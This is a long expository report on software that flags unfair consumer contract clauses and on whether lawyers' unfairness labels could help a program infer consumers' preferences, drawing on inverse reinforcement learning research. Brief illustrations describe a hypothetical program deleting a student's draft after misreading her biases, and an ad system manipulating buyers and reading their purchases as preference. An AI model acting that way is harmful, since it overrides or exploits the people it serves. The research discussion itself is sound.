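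BERT's scores on the balanced test imply that it wrongly flagged about 11% of fair sentences. In 1,000 sentences with the original proportions, it would find about 98 of the 110 unfair ones and wrongly flag about 96 fair ones. Its precision would be about 0.5 and its F1 about 0.64, not far above o3-mini's 0.58. Both would be below the 0.784 of CLAUDETTE's eight SVMs. The comparison is rough because the test sentences differ and a stricter threshold could reduce BERT's false alarms.

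Larger models did not always do better. Two general LLaMA models with 3 and 7 billion parameters scored about 0.59 after brief fine-tuning, below the 0.67 that flagging every sentence would score on a balanced test. SaulLM, a model of similar size already trained on legal documents, found 97.5% of the unfair sentences with a precision of 0.74.

The researchers also ran the fine-tuned BERT on 937 entries from a collection of online terms and policies, and it flagged 188. They estimated that about 80% of the flagged entries came from genuine terms of service, but reported no legal assessment of the flags, so the test does not measure the model's precision outside the original corpus.

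### The wording of the question

Prompted models can change their answers when the question changes slightly. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested this with five models on material that included the 755 clauses of the full *AGB-DE* test set. Lawyers had marked 37 of these clauses as potentially void. The prompts were in German and asked for a one-word answer.

| Question | Flagged by GPT-4o | Also marked by lawyers | Flagged by Llama 3.1 8B | Also marked by lawyers |
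|---|---|---|---|---|
| How would you assess this clause, void or valid? | 132 | 13 | 444 | 26 |
| Is the clause void? | 283 | 19 | 34 | 4 |
| Do you agree that the clause is void? | 234 | 16 | 83 | 4 |

Replacing the first question with the second more than doubled GPT-4o's flags but cut the smaller Llama model's by over 90%. None of the three wordings worked well. GPT-4o's best F1 score was about 0.15, with the first question.

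Braun had expected the models to be biased towards agreement, as people tend to be in surveys. Instead, the models leaned towards the word "no" in English, and most did so even when "no" meant agreeing with the statement. The bias had no consistent direction in German or Polish, so a researcher could not simply correct for it. Some of the variation may be random, since Braun tested only one prompt for each type of question.

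The Polish part of the study used the *PAC* test set, and its scoring may have reversed the "abusive" and "safe" labels, so the accuracy figures may be unreliable. Braun counts 2,333 of the 3,453 texts as abusive, but the dataset's published proportions give almost exactly that number as safe. With the neutral question, GPT-4o's accuracy was 34%, well below the 50% expected from random guessing.

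GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and o3-mini are old models by 2026 standards, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The labelled contracts in the existing corpora have been online for years and may be in newer models' training data, so newly labelled contracts would give a fairer test.

### Agreement with lawyers and agreement with courts

All these scores measure how often software agrees with the people who labelled the corpus, and a court might disagree with both. For example, the lawyers who labelled *AGB-DE* favoured consumers when courts disagreed, so a model that reproduced their labels perfectly would favour them too.

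Some false alarms may therefore be unfair clauses that the lawyers missed, and some hits may be clauses that a court would uphold. A single ruling could change many labels. The first CLAUDETTE corpus has 188 unilateral change clauses, a type the Court of Justice had not ruled on, and the best version of the detector found about 144 of them. If the Court declared them all fair, those 144 hits would become false alarms, and the same detector's precision would fall from 0.83 to roughly 0.7.

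To measure how often a detector agrees with courts, researchers would need to run it on clauses that courts have upheld as well as clauses they have struck down. None of the evaluations on the lawyer-labelled corpora does this.

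## Why the same clause can receive different labels

The corpora attach each label to a piece of text, but whether that text is judged unfair also depends on the rest of the contract, who the customer is, which country's law applies, the date, and which lawyer assesses it. Two labels on the same wording can therefore differ without either being wrong.

### The rest of the contract

In CLAUDETTE, Dropbox's sentence about San Francisco courts has the worst grade, although the next sentence exempts consumers whose national law lets them sue at home. Similarly, a sentence in the November 2021 English terms of Klarna, a payment company, gave the courts of England and Wales exclusive jurisdiction. The lawyers graded that sentence as clearly unfair, according to Galassi and colleagues, although the next one let residents of Scotland and Northern Ireland also sue in their own courts. Together, the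 two sentences seem to have given every customer in the United Kingdom a local court.

A program could find both exceptions by reading one sentence further. Other exceptions are harder to find. Oculus, which makes virtual reality headsets, put its extra terms for German users on a separate web page. Anyone who labels only the main document could mark a clause as unfair even if the linked page cancels it for German users.

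### The parties

GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged one *AGB-DE* clause as invalid. The clause is valid because it sends only merchants' disputes to the seller's local court. A consumer could probably challenge the same rule if it applied to her. Braun and Matthes then told the model to answer as a merchant's lawyer, and it said the clause was unlikely to be invalid. The model seems to have been able to apply the right rule to each kind of customer, but its first answer didn't account for the opening condition that limits the clause to merchants.

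Two consumers who accept the same document can have different rights under it. The terms of Electronic Arts, a games company, applied Korean law to customers in South Korea and sent their disputes to Korean courts. For customers in Japan, the terms applied Californian law and required any disputes outside arbitration to go to courts in San Mateo County, California. A program that analyses a customer's decision to accept these terms would need her country of residence to assign the right label.

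### The country

Klarna's Polish terms stated that Polish law applied, and lawyers graded this clause as clearly fair. Under CLAUDETTE's rules, the same clause in a contract for Portuguese customers would be potentially unfair, because a choice of law is graded clearly fair only if it is the law of the consumer's own country.

Legal systems differ more over arbitration clauses. Amazon's terms sent most disputes to binding arbitration under the Federal Arbitration Act, an American statute. Lippi and colleagues graded this clause as potentially unfair under EU law. By contrast, the US Supreme Court applied the same statute in favor of arbitration in AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion (2011). The Concepcions had sued over about $30 in sales tax on phones that AT&T advertised as free, but their contract required arbitration and banned class actions. California's courts treated many such bans in consumer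 contracts as unconscionable, meaning too unfair to enforce. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the federal statute overrode California's rule.

American courts have generally enforced consumer arbitration clauses since then. But a court can still reject a clause on grounds that apply to any contract, such as fraud, and a 2022 federal law lets people who allege sexual assault or harassment go to court even if they agreed to arbitrate.

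The Supreme Court decided whether a state could refuse to enforce AT&T's clause, not whether the clause was fair in the sense of the EU Directive. A dataset that recorded "enforceable" in America as "fair" would therefore make answers to two different questions look like a disagreement. Even if the dataset kept the questions separate, a clause like Amazon's could correctly be labelled "potentially unfair" in one row and "generally enforceable" in another.

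### The date

According to Braun and Matthes, until 2014 German online shops could not charge consumers for returning goods after withdrawing from a purchase, at least for orders over 40 euros. Customers now bear that cost. A clause charging for the return of a 60-euro jacket would therefore have been void in 2013 but could be valid in 2015. A shopper who disliked paying for the return presumably disliked it equally in both years, so a preference learner can learn nothing about her from the change in the label.

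GPT-3.5 applied the old rule to one clause in the corpus. Braun and Matthes suspect that texts about the old law were more common in the model's training data. The model also misread the clause, which promised customers free returns and was acceptable under either rule.

In other cases the label may be out of date. The lawyers applied the law as it stood when they assessed the clauses, between 2021 and 2023, and there are no plans to update the corpus unless important mistakes emerge. If a court has since changed the law, a newer model's correct answer could be marked wrong. The creation dates of most of the contracts are also unknown, so it is not always possible to work out which law applied when a company wrote a clause.

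### The lawyer

Two lawyers, one from each consumer organisation, independently assessed a small sample before dividing up the *AGB-DE* contracts. Their verdicts matched in 76% of cases. They disagreed only over how to interpret a law or court ruling, not over what a clause meant.

Many of the disagreements involved deliberately vague laws. The German Civil Code, for example, bans "unreasonably long" payment deadlines without fixing a number of days for every case. Braun and Matthes point out that a reasonable deadline in the 1970s, when letters and bank transfers took days, might be too long now. The lawyers agreed on how to interpret such wording and added their interpretations to their guidelines. If they were still in doubt, their rule was to favour the consumer.

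That rule makes the labels more consistent, but it also builds the lawyers' point of view into the corpus. Braun and Matthes acknowledge that a lawyer for a large company might read the law differently. A company lawyer who resolved every doubt the other way could produce an equally consistent corpus with fewer clauses labeled void.

The published data do not identify which of the five lawyers assessed each clause, so an outsider cannot check whether some were stricter than others.

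### Comparing the agreement figures

For CLAUDETTE, Galassi and colleagues give a Cohen's kappa of 0.871 for agreement in a footnote and attribute it to the original study. This figure is on a different scale from the 76% for *AGB-DE*, so comparing the two numbers does not show that CLAUDETTE's labels are more reliable.

The 76% is raw agreement, the share of cases in which two people gave the same answer. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement they would be expected to reach by chance:

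κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the raw agreement and pₑ the agreement expected if each person had given the same proportion of each answer but distributed them at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance agreement gives 0.

Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues (2026), in *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail*, publish enough detail to work through an example. Two legal experts judged 1,015 passages from French court decisions, each paired with an article of the Civil Code. They had to decide whether the court had applied the article without naming it. Both answered yes for 425 pairs and no for 251, so their raw agreement was 676 out of 1,015, or 66.6%. One expert answered yes half the time and the other 67% of the time. By chance they would have agreed on

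0.50 × 0.67 + 0.50 × 0.33 = 0.50

of the pairs, which gives a kappa of (0.666 − 0.500) / (1 − 0.500), or 0.33.

When one answer is rare, chance agreement is high, so even high raw agreement can mean little. In *Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation* (2024), three law students marked the prohibitions in a sample of EU rules and found only 14, 9 and 8. Their raw agreement was 95%, but a version of kappa for three people was only 0.49. For the consequences in "if–then" rules, which are much more common, raw agreement was lower, at 80%, but kappa was higher, at 0.59.

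Converting the 76% agreement for *AGB-DE* into a kappa requires knowing how many clauses each lawyer marked as void in the trial. If each marked half of them, kappa would be 0.52. If each marked 12% and they never chose the same clause, kappa would be about −0.14, slightly worse than chance.

The proportion of void clauses in the finished corpus, 4.8%, can't be used to estimate how many clauses the lawyers marked as void in the trial. If both had marked only 4.8%, they could have disagreed on at most 9.6% of the clauses, but they disagreed on 24%. At least one lawyer must therefore have marked 12% or more. The sample may have been unusually contentious, or that lawyer may have been stricter than the guidelines later required.

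CLAUDETTE's kappa of 0.871 can be roughly converted to raw agreement if we assume that it measures agreement on whether a sentence is at least potentially unfair, and that each annotator flagged 8.6% of sentences, the share in the first corpus. Chance agreement would then be about 84%, and raw agreement about 98%.

Even 98% and 76% would not be directly comparable, because the lawyers had different tasks. CLAUDETTE's rules settle many hard legal questions in advance, including the grade of every unilateral change clause. The *AGB-DE* lawyers had to answer such questions themselves, and the 76% comes from before they agreed on common interpretations. CLAUDETTE's high kappa is good evidence that its annotators applied the rules consistently, but much weaker evidence that other lawyers would accept the rules.

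### Mistakes and real differences

Most datasets give users no way to examine such disagreements. In *I beg to differ*, Braun (2023) found that every legal dataset he analysed had removed all traces of conflicting labels. The accompanying papers often gave little information about how the researchers decided on the final label. *Deciphering disagreement* reports that Braun's review covered 29 publications and found an average Cohen's kappa of 0.76.

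Some conflicts come from mistakes. Asking people to review their labels can reveal these mistakes, but it does not always improve agreement. In the study of EU legislation, the students looked again after learning where they had disagreed, but not what the others had marked. Agreement on the wording of exceptions rose from 0.61 to 0.79, which suggests that many of the original differences were slips. But agreement on complete "if–then" statements fell from 0.78 to 0.74.

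Other conflicts persist because both answers are defensible. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025), a study of the arguments in court decisions, found good reasons for either label in most disagreements and few clear mistakes. An arbiter still chose one label in each case. This is reasonable if a program needs a single answer, but the final label doesn't show that the decision was close.

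Knowing which cases the experts disputed also helps in judging software. For the French court decisions, two thirds of the best system's false alarms fell on pairs that the two experts had disputed. A false alarm can occur only where the final answer was no, and disputed pairs made up about 56% of those cases, so the false alarms were only moderately concentrated among them. Floro and colleagues compare the two thirds with the share of disputed pairs in the whole set, which was one third. That comparison overstates the effect because a third expert settled 93% of the disputes as no. The pattern appeared in all ten models tested. Nobody can run the same check on *AGB-DE*, since each clause has only one published verdict.

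Label differences between language versions should be treated separately, because the lawyers may have labelled both versions correctly. Evernote's English terms treated using the service as acceptance of the contract, which the lawyers marked as potentially unfair. The Italian version only required users to confirm their acceptance, so the lawyers left it unlabelled. Galassi and colleagues suspect a translation error. If a contract gives priority to its English version, as some in the corpus do, an Italian user could face an unfair term that does not appear in the text she read.

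Some variation has no legal meaning. One sentence in TikTok's English terms let the company delete users' content and excluded its liability for doing so. The German version split this into two sentences, so a count of unfair sentences would be one higher in German for the same provisions.

To separate mistakes from real differences, a researcher needs to know the conditions behind each verdict. *AGB-DE* provides some of this information:

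| Information | What *AGB-DE* provides |
|---|---|
| Rest of the contract | Linked by a contract number, without the clauses identifying the company |
| Assumed customer | A consumer living in Germany |
| Country | Germany |
| Date of the contract | Unknown in most cases |
| Date of the assessment | Only the overall period, 2021 to 2023 |
| Lawyer | Not identified for each clause |
| Reasons | Written in some cases, but not published |

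The assumed customer and country can be the same for the whole corpus, so recording them takes almost no work. The reasons for each verdict take more work to collect but would be especially useful, because a verdict with the relevant statute or ruling attached can be rechecked when the law changes.

When lawyers disagree about a clause, the dataset should keep each lawyer's verdict and the authority behind it. If one lawyer relied on a court in Munich and another on a court in Hamburg, "void" and "valid" could both stay in the data. A consumer organisation looking for cases to bring could then treat the clause as void, while a researcher testing software could leave it out when scoring the results.

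## How an unfairness label would enter the inference of preferences

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) formally proves that behaviour alone does not reveal preferences, even to an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation.

They describe a person with two functions. A reward function R gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1, according to how much she wants it. A planner p turns that reward function into a policy π, a complete rule for what she does in each situation. Haste, forgetfulness, false beliefs and every other source of mistakes belong to the planner. A planner and a reward are compatible with her behaviour if

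p(R) = π.

For the woman with the mobile game, R includes how much she values the right to sue over an injury, and p includes whether she opens the licence agreement before she taps "I agree".

### Why any reward fits

For any reward function, some planner produces the observed behaviour π, because we can choose a planner that outputs π regardless of the reward it receives. The woman may greatly value the right to sue or be glad to lose it, and a planner that always taps "I agree" is compatible with both.

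Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling every number in R doesn't change a rational person's choices, but this is harmless because it doesn't change the order of her preferences either. Other ambiguities disappear once the observer has watched a rational person in enough different environments. More environments may not help when her rationality is in doubt, because a planner can specify the same odd behaviour in all of them.

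The practical loss can be large. Armstrong and Mindermann measure it as regret, the value a program loses by not doing what is best for the person. Using an earlier theorem, they show that whatever a program does, its regret is at least half the worst possible under some reward function that the person's behaviour cannot rule out.

Probability theory doesn't remove the problem. The probability of a person's behaviour, given what she wants, is

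P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p),

where the sum runs over all planners. To calculate it, the observer must already have P(p), a view of which planners are likely. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Hume's argument that no collection of facts about what is can establish what ought to be.

### Why simpler explanations do not help

The usual remedy is to prefer simple explanations. A planner that ignores what its owner wants looks contrived, so one might expect a preference for simplicity to eliminate it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the object. By this measure, contrived pairs do very well:

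| Planner | Reward | What the pair implies about the woman |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs her actual behaviour, whatever the reward | Zero for everything | She wants nothing, so she never makes a mistake |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants exactly what she does, so she never makes a mistake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She hates what she does, so every action is a mistake |

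Their argument compares the complexity of each pair with that of the behaviour. Applying the planner to the reward in any compatible pair generates the behaviour, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. Each pair in the table can be built from the behaviour with a few extra lines of code, so it cannot be much more complex than the behaviour. All three are therefore close to the simplest possible explanations.

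Any sensible explanation can also be reversed. Suppose the woman values the right to sue and accepts the clause out of carelessness. If we multiply her reward by −1 and use a planner that multiplies it by −1 again before planning, the behaviour is identical, but under this explanation she wants to lose the right. Two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of a program, so simplicity cannot distinguish a person's preferences from their exact opposite.

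Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation most people would accept is more complex than those in the table, but they call this a conjecture. A sensible planner has to include the strength of each bias in each situation. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for chocolate more than what they would pay for wine, and a full account of a person would need such details. People also disagree, between cultures and within them, about what is rational, so choosing one account adds information that the behaviour doesn't contain.

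Complexity depends on the programming language, so the sensible pair could be the shortest program in a language designed for the purpose. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but whoever designs such a language has to know the right answer first. They also consider counting a program's running time as well as its length, but this does not eliminate the contrived pairs. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three contrived pairs in the table, but others could divide their complexity between planner and reward in any proportion.

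None of this matters to a company that only wants to predict sales. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about the result, points out that when two theories make the same predictions, no data can change their relative probability, and either works for prediction. This does matter to a program that negotiates contracts on the woman's behalf, because the program has to decide whether to give up her right to sue in return for a discount, and compatible rewards give opposite answers.

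Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a case close to an exploited error. A system shows people manipulative advertisements, sees them buy the product, and concludes that they like it. The purchases fit equally well with a rational buyer who wants the product whenever she sees the advertisement and with a buyer whose preferences never changed but whom the advertisement pushed into acting against them. The planner and reward notation can express the second explanation, but choosing it requires a normative assumption.

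### The same problem in recent work

Economists have a version of this result for people who plan ahead. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), choices alone cannot jointly determine a person's rewards, her beliefs about what will happen, and how much she discounts the future. In the standard model, the observer recovers only differences between the values of actions:

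log(π(a | s) / π(a′ | s)) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′),

where π(a | s) is the probability of choosing action a in situation s, and Q is the total value she expects from the action. Knowing the reward in advance makes it easier to infer beliefs. For a player who is serving, an economist can reasonably assume that winning the game is worth 1 and losing it 0. There is no such obvious number for a right to sue.

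Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, studied a simulated user who repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the results. Suppose a service works on half of all days, but the user misremembers 40% of the bad days as good. To her, 70% of days seem good (0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5). If the same distortion applies to every option, she will choose exactly like a user with an accurate memory whose options really are that good. Biechy and colleagues proved that an observer who sees only the choices learns nothing about which of the two users is making them. In their simulations, classifiers trained on 20,000 choice histories were right 50% of the time.

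An observer who also saw the true results could tell the users apart. An observer who deliberately made an option fail could also do this if the user had confirmation bias that grew with her confidence in the option. In one simulation, sixteen forced failures in a row were enough. Biechy and colleagues warn that forcing so many failures would be far too disruptive for real people, and the method can fail when the bias is fixed. They have not settled whether choices alone could reveal confirmation bias.

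Their simulated user at least gets a result after every choice. A consumer who accepts an exclusion of liability normally learns nothing about its effect unless she is injured, so her later choices will rarely show that she regrets it. This lack of feedback also limits methods that rely on people getting better at choosing. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) infers the preferences of someone who is still learning to choose well. It proves guarantees for some combinations of learner and method, and shows that guarantees are impossible for others.

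### Assuming particular biases

One solution is to specify the planner's likely mistakes in advance. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model that treats her choices as rational apart from random errors could predict them well and still be wrong about what she values.

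Their own model allows for false beliefs and for temptation. It divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where a larger k means more impatience. For some values of k, a person will choose $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30 days, but take the $100 when the thirtieth day arrives. Some simulated people foresee that they will give in to temptation and others do not. Given what a person did, the model calculates the probabilities of many combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience and random noise.

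In one test, a person walking through a small town ate at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. On the way to the café she took a long detour that avoided passing a doughnut shop. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café, because a person avoiding temptation would take such a detour. A version of the model that left out temptation inferred that she preferred doughnuts and treated the detour as noise.

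Evans and colleagues compared this with the judgment of 50 people. Of these, 54% also inferred a preference for the café. The paper gives a margin of error of 7 percentage points, but the usual formula for 50 independent answers gives about 14, so opinion may have been evenly split. Human judgment is also an odd test of whether the model is right about preferences, since the simulated walker has no opinion of her own to compare with the model's inference. Evans and colleagues say that the field needs standards other than human judgment.

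Another of their examples is closer to an unread contract. The walker passes a noodle shop that is closed and goes on to the café. Her route suggests that she wanted noodles if she believed the shop was open, but it is no evidence either way if she knew it was closed. In the same way, what a consumer's acceptance reveals about her preference about a clause depends on whether she knew the clause was there.

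Mistakes can even make preferences easier to infer, provided the observer knows about them. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a rational person near a dangerous hole, who walks away from it whichever of two prizes she prefers. An overoptimistic person takes the risk and heads for her favourite, which reveals her preference. Similarly, a consumer who wrongly believed she could cross out clauses in a standard form would reveal which ones she disliked.

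Assuming the wrong bias can cause harm. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights because she underestimated the work. A program that assumed she was impatient might conclude that she enjoys writing at night, and delete the draft so that she could do it again.

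More data does not correct such an error. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a program that is slightly wrong about a person's aims or how randomly she acts, and finds a bias that no number of demonstrations removes. The bias is small if the program is nearly right. But *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that in some settings a tiny error in the assumed behaviour can cause an almost unlimited error in the inferred reward.

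Two recent methods make weaker assumptions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) recovers a set of possible rewards instead of one, given a declared limit on how far each person falls short of the best behaviour. For contracts, someone would have to declare a limit on how much consumers lose by their choices.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) deals with the human ratings that developers use to train language models. Methods that learn from these ratings often use a number, β, for how reliably people choose the better of two responses. When β is zero, choices are random and carry no information. The paper's method varies β with the response instead of using one value for all ratings. It does not set β for a whole scenario, because that would also discount the ratings of responses that avoided the bias.

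An unfairness label could enter in the same way, as a reason to lower β for one clause. The program would learn little about the right to sue from the woman's tap, but could still learn that she wanted the game. If it lowered β for the whole contract, it would lose that information as well. The program would still need a number for how far to lower β, which the label does not provide.

### Learning the biases from data

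Shah and colleagues tested whether software could learn the planner instead. They simulated twelve kinds of demonstrator moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some demonstrators were optimal, and others were short-sighted, impatient, overconfident or underconfident. Half of the twelve kinds also acted with random noise.

The software had to infer the rewards from 8,000 demonstrations. In one version, it was given the rewards for 7,000 of them and used those to learn how the demonstrator planned. In another, it was given no rewards but started with a planner trained to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together. Shah and colleagues scored each method by the reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred goals, as a percentage of the maximum.

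| Method | Average score | Accuracy in predicting an optimal demonstrator's moves |
|---|---|---|
| Assume that the demonstrator is optimal | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Assume that better actions are more likely | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting near optimal | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from scratch | 2.6% | 72.4% |

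The last row illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's result in practice. When the software did not assume that the demonstrator was competent, it predicted her moves best but learned almost nothing useful about what she wanted. Choosing a method by its predictions would therefore mean choosing the worst one for inferring her preferences.

Shah and colleagues were cautious about learned planners because the neural network that imitated planning was imprecise. Replacing it with an exact planner raised the score for an optimal demonstrator from 86.9% to 98.1%, and they concluded that the loss of precision outweighs the benefit of learning biases. Their full results are more favourable to learning, because they show that an exact planner is better only if its model of the demonstrator is approximately right. The same exact planner scored only 8.7% when the demonstrator chose with random noise,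 and its average over all twelve demonstrators was 71.9%, well below that of the learned planners.

Schwarzer and colleagues drop the planner. They train a network on behaviour paired with known rewards, so that it predicts the reward directly from the behaviour. On Shah and colleagues' grids, this came close to the maximum score for every kind of demonstrator. It also worked for a simulated robot arm that had to pick up and place an object, although the demonstrations only gestured towards the goal. The arm covered about 82% of the distance to the goal, compared with 90% for one trained on the true reward.

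The method has demanding requirements. The robot experiments used up to 1,280 tasks, with known rewards for 10,000 situations in each. People must also behave the same way when the method is used as they did in the training data. For contracts, the training data would have to record what each consumer really wanted, which an unfairness label doesn't. Even with unlimited data, the method converges on the average reward among people who behave in the same way. If 30% of those who tap "I agree" would refuse the clause and the rest are content, it infers the same average reward for all of them.

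### A worked example with a label

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there are only two explanations for the woman's acceptance of a clause:

- Hypothesis A: she knows the clause and accepts it for the price.
- Hypothesis B: she has not read the clause and would refuse it if she understood it.

Each is a planner paired with a reward. Under A, an informed planner serves a reward that puts little value on the right to sue. Under B, a planner that skips the text serves a reward that puts a high value on it. Assume that both predict acceptance with probability 0.95 and that they start out equally likely. After she accepts,

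P(B | accepts) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.5.

Further acceptances would not help, because both sides of the comparison would shrink by the same factor.

Now suppose a lawyer labels the clause unfair. Assume that such a label has a probability of 0.4 if A is true and 0.8 if B is true, whether or not she accepts. Then

P(B | accepts, unfair) = 0.8 / (0.4 + 0.8) = 2/3.

Out of 1,000 such acceptances, A would explain 500, of which 200 would involve a clause labelled unfair. B would explain the other 500, of which 400 would involve such a clause. B therefore explains 400 of the 600 acceptances that involve a labelled clause. If the label had the same probability under both hypotheses, each would explain half of those acceptances, and the label would not help to distinguish A from B. Random labelling errors bring the two probabilities closer together and so weaken the evidence.

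A "fair" label lowers the probability of B to a quarter, because only 100 of the 400 clauses that the lawyer labels fair come from B. With an official list of banned clauses, an entry would also raise the probability of B to two thirds if unfair clauses were equally likely to be listed under either hypothesis. The absence of an entry would barely lower it.

When several clauses in one contract are labelled unfair, the second and third labels add less evidence than the first, because a company that drafts one harsh clause is likely to draft others. A program that treated three unfair clauses as independent evidence would put the probability of B at 8/9, which is too high.

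The example also omits consumers who lack bargaining power. Under a third hypothesis, C, the woman has read the clause and dislikes it, but accepts because every competitor has the same one. Suppose all three hypotheses are equally likely at first and give the same probability of acceptance, and the label has a probability of 0.8 under C as well as B. After the label, A has a probability of 20%, and B and C have 40% each. The program can be 80% confident that she would prefer the contract without the clause, but the probability that she made a mistake has risen only from 33% to 40%.

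### Where the two probabilities come from

The inference in the example with two hypotheses depends entirely on the figures of 0.4 and 0.8, which the corpora cannot supply. The corpora do not record which consumers had read a clause or would have refused it, so nobody can use them to count labels separately under A and B.

At best, a researcher could match the labels with contracts that consumers had accepted and find the overall share of unfair clauses. In the example it is 60%, but other pairs of probabilities give the same share:

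| Probability of an "unfair" label under A | Probability under B | Overall share labelled unfair | Probability of B after the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 60% | 67% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 60% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 60% | 33% |

With equal starting probabilities, a share of 60% is consistent with any answer from 17% to 83%. Labelling more contracts would make the 60% estimate more precise but would not narrow that range.

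The bottom row is possible. A consumer who accepts an unfair clause because she knows it cannot be enforced would count towards A. If there were many people like her, the label would be evidence against a mistake. Establishing whether the probabilities differ, and in which direction, requires evidence about consumers.

Anyone who uses the labels in this way therefore makes a normative assumption about how unfair clauses relate to mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann think that people must share many such assumptions, because they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. The assumption needed here has to be about the choices of the people who accepted the clauses, but the lawyers were assessing the clauses themselves, so their labels don't directly record that agreement.

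Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that how a person reached her decision is another source of information. In their example, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win his money and be judging the cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and be judging his confident manner, which suggests that he has an even better hand. Her call fits both motives, but her reasoning would show which one she had. For a contract, a record of whether the woman opened the terms would be a very crude substitute for her reasoning. It might show that she had not read the clause, but not that she would have refused it.

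Drawing her attention to the clause and letting her choose again would be more informative. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) does something similar with people who demonstrate a task to a robot. The robot first collects ordinary demonstrations, in which people may overlook some features of the task. It then directs their attention to a neglected feature and collects more. The method assumes that people want the same thing throughout but that their attention varies, so it gives the two sets of demonstrations separate reliability settings. The researchers tuned those settings with simulated feedback.

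A researcher could explain clauses to consumers who had already accepted them, see which ones they now refused, and compare how often the refused clauses and the still-accepted clauses carried an unfairness label. That would give estimates of the two probabilities. Treating the second choice as what a person really wants would still be a normative assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of the questions changed how people described their own values. A consumer who hears about a rare injury just before choosing may refuse a clause that she would accept after hearing about the price, and the researcher would have to decide which answer to count.

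## Whether an unfair clause marks a consumer's mistake

The argument for using unfairness labels as evidence of mistakes has three premises:

1. Consumers who accept unfair clauses would refuse them if they were informed.
2. Courts and lawyers call a clause unfair because informed consumers would refuse it.
3. A label with that basis is evidence that a consumer who accepted the clause made a mistake.

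Much depends on what "refuse" means. If the woman with the mobile game could delete any sentence of Rovio's licence without giving anything up, she would presumably delete the exclusion of liability, but by that standard every buyer would also delete the price. If she could refuse the clause only by giving up the game, she might accept it even after a lawyer had explained it to her. The most useful version of the premise is that she would refuse the clause if the company also offered the game without it, at whatever price it would then charge. Companies hardly ever offer that choice, so the evidence on the first premise is indirect.

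### How few people open the terms

In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 companies that sold software online. Only one or two of every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those who opened it read only a small portion.

An earlier version of the study, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009), used a smaller sample and describes the method in more detail. The researchers had a record of every web page that members of 45,091 households visited in one month and how long they stayed on each. They counted anyone who kept a licence open for at least one second as having opened it. Many visitors to a software site do not intend to buy, so the researchers tried stricter and looser definitions of a shopper, but the share of shoppers who opened a licence stayed between 0.1% and 0.2%.

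Almost none of these shoppers, therefore, read a clause on the site and decided to accept it. Some may have known roughly what it said from a review or an earlier purchase. We cannot tell from the data what the rest would have done if they had read it.

### Not worth reading, or misjudged

It is often sensible not to read contract terms. *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud* (Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, 2019) cites an estimate that reading privacy policies would take the average person 244 hours a year. The few people who opened licences in the software study also seem to have considered whether reading was worthwhile. They were more likely to look when the company was small or the product was freeware, which might make a buyer suspicious.

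Suppose that reading a licence would take the woman half an hour, which she values at €10. One clause has a 1 in 10,000 chance of costing her €20,000 in lost compensation, an expected loss of €2, so reading would cost her more than she could expect to save. If the game is worth €5 more to her than its price, she would accept the clause even if someone explained it to her for free. Neither skipping the licence nor accepting the clause is then a mistake.

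Suppose another service is worth €20 more to her than its price, but its licence has a renewal clause that will cost her €30 on average because she tends to forget deadlines. She accepts, assuming there is no such clause. If she knew about it, she would walk away and be €10 better off. But if only one licence in fifty contains such a clause, reading them all would save her an average of 20 cents per licence and cost her €10 per licence. It is therefore still sensible for her not to read licences, even though accepting this one is an exploited error.

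A program that learns from her choices should treat the two cases differently. Her acceptance of the compensation clause is very weak evidence of how she values the right to sue. In the renewal case, she misunderstood the contract she accepted, so the program would learn more by finding out what she thought it contained.

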